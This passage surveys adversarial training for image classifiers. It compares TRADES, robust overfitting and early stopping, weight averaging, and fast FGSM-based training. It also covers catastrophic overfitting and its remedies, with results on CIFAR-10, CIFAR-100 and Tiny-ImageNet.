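Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training in 2017, using MNIST at ε = 0.3. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, and they kept doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same class, although the same designs could classify digits accurately when trained on unaltered images. The loss on adversarial examples fell as capacity grew.

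The training objective favors this collapse when constant predictions have a lower loss under attack than predictions that depend on the image. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability for every image has a cross-entropy of 2.30 under any attack. If a small network instead uses the image to distinguish the digits, and the attack can cut the correct class's probability to 1%, its loss is 4.61.

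The usual networks for CIFAR-10 are ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and about 11 million weights, and the WideResNets, which have several times as many weights. All of these are tiny by present standards, but the larger ones are generally more robust.

### TRADES

Training only on adversarial examples leaves no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two groups:

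robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary.

Minimizing natural error can conflict with minimizing robust error. For example, suppose points on a line are labeled positive and negative in alternating stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but a change of ε can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong about half the points, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is only 50%.

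Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 on the altered one, and a single other class has the remaining probability. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1 the two terms have similar weight, while with β = 6 the second is 1.36 and dominates. The attack in TRADES maximises the divergence, and it must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the divergence has zero gradient at the image itself.

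Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β, which they write as 1/λ, with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and 40-step PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST the loss of clean accuracy was negligible, probably because the task is easier.

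With a WideResNet and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Much of this difference came from when training stopped rather than from the training objective.

### Robust overfitting

Neural networks trained on unaltered images usually keep improving, or at least do not get worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks can get worse. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern known as robust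 overfitting.

The table compares the network at the end of training with the checkpoint (a saved copy) that had the highest robust accuracy. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust: best | Robust: end | Clean: best checkpoint | Clean: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
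| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robustness fell, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet result is less certain because Rice and colleagues obtained it by continuing to train a published network, its accuracy swung widely between epochs, and clean accuracy also fell. On CIFAR-10, robustness fell less under ℓ2 budgets, by 2.7 points.

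Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness that can happen in one-step training. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting appears only on images the network has not trained on.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. For a smaller network, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

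Early stopping also changed the comparison with TRADES. On the same architecture and under the same 20-step attack, plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy at its best checkpoint, slightly above the published TRADES result. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. TRADES had its published lead because an early checkpoint of it was compared with a late checkpoint of PGD training.

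More recent tests with AutoAttack also show little difference in robustness between TRADES and PGD training. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained ResNet-18 networks three times with each method. On average, TRADES was 0.9 points more robust than PGD training on CIFAR-10 but about 0.5 points less robust on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. TRADES remains useful for choosing a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but there is little evidence that it improves robustness in general.

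Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, but none beat early stopping when used alone. Penalties on large weights left robust accuracy at 47.0% or lower at the end of training. Masking out a square of each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but lowered the peak. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy at both the peak and the end of training, but it still fell between the two. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

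Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a network can fit its adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still be robust on new images if the data are good enough, the classes are well separated and the budget is suitable. The proof shows only that such networks exist, so training may not find them.

### Weight averaging and weight perturbation

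Two other remedies look for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. An example with one weight shows why flatness should help. Let the training loss be c(w − 1)² and the test loss c(w − 1.1)², so the two curves have the same shape but slightly different minima. Training finds w = 1, where the training loss is zero and the test loss is 0.01c. The test loss is therefore 0.01 if the curves are flat (c = 1), but 1 if they are steep (c = 100).

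Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, a, and after every training update moves it slightly towards the current weights w:

a ← 0.999a + 0.001w

The developer uses the average a as the final network. If a weight keeps bouncing between 0.8 and 1.2 and its best value is 1, its average settles near 1, although no single update may land there. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, weights from 1,000 updates earlier, or about two and a half epochs, still count about 37% as much as the newest ones. Averaging reduces the influence of any one late, overfitted set of weights and needs no extra gradient computations.

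Weight perturbation makes flatness part of the objective. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a worst-case change v to the weights themselves. With ρ(w) as the loss on adversarial examples, training minimises

ρ(w + v) = ρ(w) + [ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)]

The term in brackets is the rise in loss when the weights move in a bad direction, so it is large in a steep valley. In the one-weight example, a change of 0.1 from w = 1 adds 0.01 to the loss in the flat valley and 1 in the steep one. The method limits v in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, since the same change could be trivial in one layer and large in another.

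The computation resembles PGD applied to the weights. *Quality-Agnostic Deepfake Detection with Intra-model Collaborative Learning* (2023), which uses the method to detect faked images, moves the weights in the gradient direction that raises the loss and projects them back inside the limit. Training then lowers the loss at that point. If computing v takes one step, each batch needs one more gradient computation, for a total of 12 instead of 11 with ten-step PGD.

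Some evidence suggests that these methods work because they flatten the loss. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that several studies link flatter losses to a smaller gap between robustness on training and test images, and that most remedies for robust overfitting find flatter solutions. This evidence is largely correlational, but weight perturbation targets flatness directly and improves robustness.

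Wang and colleagues list published results for both methods on a close relative of ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| Weight perturbation | 81.11% | 50.09% | 54.10% | 25.16% |

Their own plain PGD training of ResNet-18 gave 46.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25.02% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. This suggests a gain of about three points on CIFAR-10 and less than one on CIFAR-100, though the networks and training schedules differ. Weight averaging looks preferable, with similar robustness, higher clean accuracy and less computation.

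### Reconciling clean and robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues tried to raise both clean and robust accuracy. They began with the training images that a network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Changing how strongly they perturbed these borderline images in training hardly affected the final robustness, and a moderate perturbation improved clean accuracy. But perturbing the other images less made the network much less robust.

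Their method, RAAT, therefore perturbs borderline images by only a tenth of the budget. It also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blended image should match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 with plain PGD training and with RAAT, each averaged over three runs.

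| Dataset | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 50.34% → 53.50% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 28.71% → 29.24% | 25.02% → 25.65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.32% → 46.77% | 21.52% → 22.28% | 17.07% → 17.88% |

The gains remain under AutoAttack, although on CIFAR-10 the gain shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.2. RAAT's lead over an older method that compares two attacked copies of each image is only 0.2 to 0.3 points under AutoAttack, about as much as the scores vary between runs. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, TRADES was marginally more robust than RAAT (51.88% versus 51.76%) but about two points less accurate on clean images. RAAT seems to improve the balance between clean accuracy and robustness more than it improves robustness itself.

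### Rescaling activations

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network as well as its training. It adds a module, A3, near the end of the network to rescale the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. A3 learns which channels (groups of activations) to select for each image. If the activations have a total size of 1,000 and the selected channels account for 100, A3 computes ln(101)/ln(1001) = 0.67, then multiplies the selected channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67.

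During training, A3 also multiplies the same channels by 1.67 and 1.33 to make an amplified copy of the activations. Extra loss terms push the weakened version to classify adversarial examples better than the amplified version classifies images. A3 uses only the weakened version at test time. The table gives the accuracy of PGD-trained ResNet-18 with and without A3.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
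|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.04% → 84.37% | 59.26% → 57.50% | 50.33% → 51.10% |
| FGSM | 56.96% → 62.43% | 29.83% → 33.89% | 23.83% → 25.46% |
| PGD-20 | 49.12% → 58.66% | 25.17% → 32.34% | 20.34% → 22.97% |
| PGD-100 | 47.51% → 57.01% | 24.16% → 31.78% | 19.91% → 22.02% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% → 47.28% | 21.26% → 24.36% | 16.42% → 18.25% |

A3's gains are smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, by more than two thirds on CIFAR-10 and more than half on CIFAR-100, but they still range from 1.8 to 3.1 points.

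Another experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues helps explain the difference. They switched the module off at test time in a CIFAR-10 network trained with it. Accuracy fell from 58.66% to 51.56% under PGD-20, but only from 47.28% to 46.72% under AutoAttack. Most of the real gain therefore seems to come from the extra training, while the rescaling at test time mainly makes PGD less effective.

Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found none of the signs they looked for. PGD became stronger with more steps and larger budgets, and the black-box Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. These checks cannot rule out partial gradient masking. An adaptive attack is worth trying because the gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack is almost ten points, compared with three for the plain network.

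The size of A3's gain also depends on the baseline. For ResNet-18 with plain PGD training, Gonçalves and colleagues measured AutoAttack accuracy of 44.28% on CIFAR-10 and 21.26% on CIFAR-100, while Wang and colleagues measured 46.74% and 25.02%. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 baseline is higher than the 24.36% that A3 achieved. Robust overfitting may explain part of the difference between the baselines. Gonçalves and colleagues trained for 25 epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, while Wang and colleagues trained for ten and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. The weaker baselines also have higher clean accuracy, the pattern that Rice and colleagues found late in training.

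## Fast adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Full adversarial training with 10-step PGD uses 10 of its 11 gradient computations per batch for the attack. Fast adversarial training uses only one for the attack, or builds the attack from the same gradient computation that updates the weights, and often still produces a robust network. But sometimes the network loses all its robustness to many-step attacks partway through training, usually within one epoch.

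### Free training

One backward pass through a network can produce the gradient for its weights and the gradient for the image together. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses both. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out its loop:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Compute the gradients for δ and for the weights in one backward pass.
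3. Move δ by ε along the sign of its gradient, clip it to the budget, and update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch, typically eight times in all, before moving on.

Each repeat takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. The developer compensates by making fewer passes through the dataset, so 12 passes with eight repeats take as much computation as 96 ordinary epochs. The original version still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10 because it needed the equivalent of about 200 epochs.

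The leftover perturbation is an odd starting point, since the attack made it for different images. Wong and colleagues suspected that it helped only because it was nonzero, and that random noise would work just as well.

### FGSM with a random start

Their own method goes back to FGSM and changes only the starting point:

1. Set each entry of δ to a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ, and move each entry of δ by α along the sign of its gradient.
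3. Clip δ to the budget.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on x + δ.

Each batch needs two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the weights. Wong and colleagues also sped up training with lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. They measured robust accuracy using PGD-50 with ten restarts.

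| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, start left over from previous batch | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
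| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| Free training, eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The training times roughly follow the number of gradient computations. FGSM training ran for 30 epochs with two gradient computations per batch, free training for 96 epochs with one, and PGD-7 training for 40 epochs with eight.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the PGD-7 network was 4.6 points more robust than the best FGSM network. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. FGSM matched only the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker attack.

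Most of the time saved came from changes other than the one-step attack. With the faster schedule and arithmetic, FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes and PGD-7 training in 17.5. The original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. The faster schedule, faster arithmetic and different network therefore made PGD training about 280 times faster, and switching to a one-step attack sped up training by a further factor of less than three.

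Fast adversarial training produces real robustness when it goes well. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one with FGSM and one with PGD. Using an exact verifier, they proved 96.8% of test images safe at ε = 0.1 for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network.

### A collapse within one epoch

Two rows of the table show a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Both networks had been fairly robust earlier in training, so stopping early kept them robust. In this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images, while the network still resists the one-step attack used in training.

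Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Their ResNet-18, trained on plain FGSM examples at ε = 8/255, lost its robustness around epoch 23.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

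Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Until the collapse, FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed collapses more closely by saving the network every few dozen batches. The steepest part of the collapse took about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well. Accuracy under a very short PGD attack (three steps of 2/255) was just as misleading, rising to 86%.

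The images failed at different times, and about 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one. Images that the network had classified by a small margin before the collapse tended to fail first, and the images failed in a broadly similar order in a second training run.

A collapsed network rarely recovers by itself. Once it can easily classify FGSM examples, training on them is much like training on unaltered images and no longer pushes the network toward robustness.

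### Too little variety or too large a step

Wong and colleagues suspected that networks learn to resist only the uniform changes that FGSM makes. With a zero start, FGSM moves nearly every colour value by exactly ε. A random start followed by a step of 2ε also moves every value to the edge of its range. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the changes that fooled it tended to lie further inside the budget than usual.

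Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training a network on ten-step PGD examples after pushing every pixel change out to −ε or ε. The network did not collapse, and it reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on full-sized changes is therefore not enough to cause a collapse if the attack takes several steps to find them.

They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the changes smaller, since a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. For a step of α, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a colour value is

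√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At ε = 8/255, this gives about 7/255 for a step of 10/255, and the full 8/255 for a step of 16/255, the setting that collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with FGSM without a random start, using a step of 7/255. With early stopping, the network reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. FGSM with the full 8/255 step reached only 36.35%.

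The size of the changes cannot fully explain the collapse either. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that a later method, N-FGSM, prevents collapse while making the changes larger.

### The loss stops being nearly linear

FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. This is nearly true when training begins, because an untrained ResNet-18 has a gradient alignment of about 0.85. When alignment drops to almost zero, the gradient at the starting point no longer indicates where the loss is high.

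Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the change to one filter in a very small network. The network had a single layer of four filters, each of which computes a weighted sum over every small patch of the image. When trained with FGSM at ε = 10/255, it collapsed in the same way as the ResNet. One filter had become a kind of edge detector, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and so amplifies noise. On an unaltered image, most of the units fed by this filter were off, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient then passed through different units, so it pointed in a different direction. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about where it had been before the collapse.

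They could not find particular filters that were responsible in deep networks. Their account explains well why FGSM stops working, but not why training makes the loss curved.

### Overfitting to one step size

When the loss curves sharply, FGSM can lower it instead of raising it. In the earlier example of an image with one pixel, suppose the loss curves more, so that changing the pixel by δ raises the loss by δ(0.8ε − δ). The slope at δ = 0 is still positive, so FGSM moves to δ = ε, where the loss is 0.2ε² lower than on the unaltered image. FGSM steps past the most harmful change, which is δ = 0.4ε.

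Researchers call such cases abnormal adversarial examples, and some have treated them as a cause of collapse. Training on them lowers the loss at a point where it is already low but does not lower the peak. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that these examples probably do not start the collapse. In one FGSM run, gradient alignment started to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than alignment did. These examples seem more likely to be a result of the curvature, which they may then make worse.

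Teymourian and colleagues also attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. It classified most images correctly after a step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply after a step of 2/255. When they stepped against the gradient instead of along it, the network was robust at 2/255 but failed at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the network has learned a low loss at the distance where its training examples lie, but has a ridge of high loss closer to the original image, which PGD's smaller steps can find.

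One explanation for the collapse is that the training steps are large, fixed in size and too similar in direction. The experiment that pushed PGD changes to the edge of the budget counts against part of this explanation, because those changes were also fixed in size but did not cause collapse. A fixed size seems to cause collapse mainly when a single gradient determines the direction.

### Shortcuts in the images and the perturbations

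Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the data, and they did so by causing collapses on purpose. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own simple pattern v(y), made of the values −1 and 1, and added it faintly to every image of that class:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

The pattern's usefulness depends on its strength β. An attacker with budget ε can weaken the pattern by up to ε, so if β is much larger than ε, the pattern survives any such attack and is enough for robust classification. If β is much smaller than ε, the network doesn't use the pattern. If β is close to ε, the pattern is excellent for classifying unaltered images but not enough for classifying attacked ones.

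FGSM training collapsed in exactly that middle range. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, it did not collapse on the original images, but it did when the images carried a pattern about as strong as the budget. The result also held on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and other datasets, on a larger network, and under the ℓ2 norm.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the network had learned by showing it images without the pattern and images with the wrong class's pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the network used both the photograph and the pattern until about epoch 8. It then collapsed and relied on the pattern alone, as a network trained without any attack does. A PGD-trained network kept using both. They conclude that collapse is a shortcut in which the network relies on easy, fragile features instead of learning complicated, robust ones.

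This is the strongest evidence about causes, because it comes from changing the data rather than observing a training run. It shows that fragile features can trigger a collapse, but not that the same kind of features cause collapses when training on ordinary photographs.

The network could also learn a shortcut from the perturbation. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. If a network can identify the class from the perturbation alone, for instance when it is added to a plain grey image, it can classify the example without using the photograph. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that, after a collapse, the label information in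 some images' perturbations transfers to other images.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare this collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They kept a running average of the FGSM sign pattern for each class and penalised patterns that came close to it. With this penalty, random-start FGSM training no longer collapsed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The result supports their theory only weakly, because penalties based on quite different theories also prevent collapse.

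The explanations are mostly compatible. A fragile feature may cause the network's loss to curve, the curvature makes FGSM miss the harmful changes, and the label information in FGSM's changes makes its examples easy to classify. The evidence is most direct for the second step, because alignment falls before PGD accuracy in Pan's runs and in those of Teymourian and colleagues.

### More noise

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against the attack suddenly dropped. This check adds very little computation, but stopping cuts training short. Clean accuracy was about 71% with early stopping, compared with about 84% and 85% for the two successful FGSM settings with a random start.

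N-FGSM (de Jorge et al., 2022) uses a larger random start. It adds noise between −2ε and 2ε, takes a step of ε, and does not clip the result back to the budget. If the step and the noise are unrelated, the typical change to a colour value is √(4/3 + 1) · ε, or about 1.5ε, compared with 0.9ε for the best setting of Wong and colleagues.

The method still needs only two gradient computations per batch. Teymourian and colleagues attribute its success to the variety of changes it produces. The method can reduce accuracy on clean images, though, because the network has to classify images with much more noise than the attacker is allowed to add.

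### Penalties on curvature

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss:

L(x + δ) + λ · [1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is random noise within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and λ when they are at right angles.

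Lowering this penalty requires computing how a gradient changes with the weights, which takes a second backward pass through the first. On average, this made training three times slower than plain FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with GradAlign even after 200 epochs, but it collapsed in all three runs when Zhao and colleagues tested it at twice the usual budget.

ELLE, a later method, avoids gradients of gradients by comparing only losses. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a third point c on the line between them, at a fraction t of the way from a to b. Its penalty is

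[L(c) − (1 − t) · L(a) − t · L(b)]²

If the loss is a straight line between a and b, this is zero. For example, the first version of the one-pixel loss is δ(1.2ε − δ). With a at δ = 0, b at δ = ε and c halfway between them, the loss rises by 0 at a and 0.2ε² at b, so a straight line would give a rise of 0.1ε² at c. The actual rise is 0.35ε², and ELLE penalises the square of the difference. The method needs three extra forward passes per batch and the memory to backpropagate through them. Teymourian and colleagues found that it resisted collapse on difficult medical images but needed substantially more computing resources than the least demanding methods.

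Another penalty, AAER, targets only abnormal examples, which are images whose loss falls during the attack. The penalty depends on their share of the batch and how far their losses fell. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, however, training with AAER's published settings gave only 1.89% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the medical dataset PathMNIST.

### Remembered starting points and label removal

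FGSM-PGI starts the attack on each image from perturbations found earlier in training rather than from noise. A good starting point lets a single step do some of the work of several. FGSM-MEP, a method of this kind, builds up a running average of the perturbations from earlier epochs. It also penalises the network if its outputs change much between the starting point and the finished example. With f for the outputs and δ₀ for the remembered start, the penalty is

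β · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

The network already computes both outputs during the attack and the weight update, so the main extra requirement is memory. Storing a perturbation for every training image takes about 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10, which is manageable, but about 190 billion for ImageNet at 224×224.

LIET, the method from the paper on label information, is meant to remove that information from the perturbations so that the network has to rely on the image itself. It probably adds little computation. Pan calls LIET the strongest published fast method, and reports that the strongest methods with two passes per batch train in 0.7 to 0.8 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

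Other researchers change the labels. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) attributes collapse to an imbalance between the attack and the weight updates, and relaxes the labels during training to keep the loss within a suitable range. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) varies both the perturbation and the supervision according to the network's confidence on each image.

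### Steps that adapt to the loss

SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the attack's step when the loss begins to curve. It grew out of a warning signal that they call PertAlign:

PertAlign = cos(∇L(x + η), ∇L(x + η + δ))

The formula resembles gradient alignment, but the second gradient comes from the finished adversarial example rather than from a random point. FGSM training already computes the first gradient for its attack, and it gets the second by extending the backward pass for the weights one more layer, to the image. PertAlign therefore adds almost no computation, while GradAlign's penalty needs extra passes. In the run described above, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated.

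The same two gradients can be used to estimate the best step size. Let g be the gradient at the start, p the list of its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope after the step, as a fraction of the slope before it, is

r = (p₁g′₁ + … + pₙg′ₙ) / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

If the slope falls at a steady rate, from 1 to r over a distance of α, it reaches zero and the loss peaks at a distance of α/(1 − r). In the first one-pixel example, a step of 0.25ε reduces the slope from 1.2ε to 0.7ε, so r is 0.583 and the formula gives 0.6ε, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

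SORA makes this rule more stable in practice. It replaces r with a running average v over recent batches, and replaces α in the numerator with a constant:

step = the smaller of 2ε and 0.02/(1 − v)

If v is 1 or more, the step is 2ε. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and this step. Because the rule uses a constant, it no longer computes the true peak, but the step still shrinks as the loss becomes more curved. At ε = 8/255, the step drops below its maximum only when v is under about 0.68.

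On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for all but a few early batches, so its success there must come mostly from randomizing the size of the changes to the images rather than from adapting the step. On PathMNIST, the step kept changing, and removing the rule that adapts it cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random sizes lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that varying the size matters less on this dataset than the idea of epsilon overfitting implies.

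### Restraining or resetting the weights

Zhao and colleagues noticed that collapsed networks contain some weights far larger than the average for their layer. This fits the small network of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in which the edge-detecting filter kept growing after the collapse while the others did not. Their penalty for each weight w, given an average size w̄ in its layer, is approximately

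e^(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) · |w − w̄|

The exponential penalty is close to zero for ordinary weights. It is 0.007 for a weight that differs from w̄ by five times w̄, and 7.4 for one that differs by twelve times w̄. In a test with ordinary training, computing the penalty lengthened a run from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. A standard penalty on all large weights did not prevent the loss of robustness, and cutting off the outliers left training unstable.

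Pan's remedy instead reverses the collapse. Pan kept a running average of the weights during FGSM training and found that the averaged network stayed robust while the network being trained collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD-10. Pan concludes that the collapse barely affects the training loss, so training does not reverse it.

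That is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that FGSM accuracy doubled, which should lower the training loss considerably. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident, may explain part of the difference. At the level Pan used, even the best possible predictions have a loss of roughly 1.5, compared with 2.3 for guessing, so large changes in accuracy produce only small changes in the loss.

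The remedy is to measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and reset the current weights to their average if accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far. Pan combined this with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

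The timing of the reset strongly affects final accuracy. In one run, resetting at a drop of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run ended at 7.94%, because the reset came one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the averaged weights. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training because its averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too.

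The resets need no extra computation if the developer already measures PGD accuracy after each epoch, but the training loss needs a third forward pass, which raises the time per run to 1.05 hours. The resets also depend on PGD-10 detecting the collapse. One run without resets kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the images set aside while its robustness on the test set disappeared, and Pan knows of no measurement on those images that would have detected this.

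## Fast and full training compared under the same attacks

Researchers have usually tested each fast method on their own choice of network and training schedule, so the published scores are hard to compare with each other or with full training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) implemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one program and used each to train networks under the same conditions.

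### A benchmark with equal conditions

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet. Each run lasted 100 epochs and used only the dataset's own training images. They ran every method with three random seeds and kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out training images. They then attacked that checkpoint with PGD, AutoAttack and the CR attack.

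Pan and Yao do not state the perturbation budget, but it is almost certainly 8/255. Under AutoAttack, their PGD networks with weight averaging scored 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and 26.90% on CIFAR-100, close to the 49.89% and 25.83% others have published for weight averaging at that budget.

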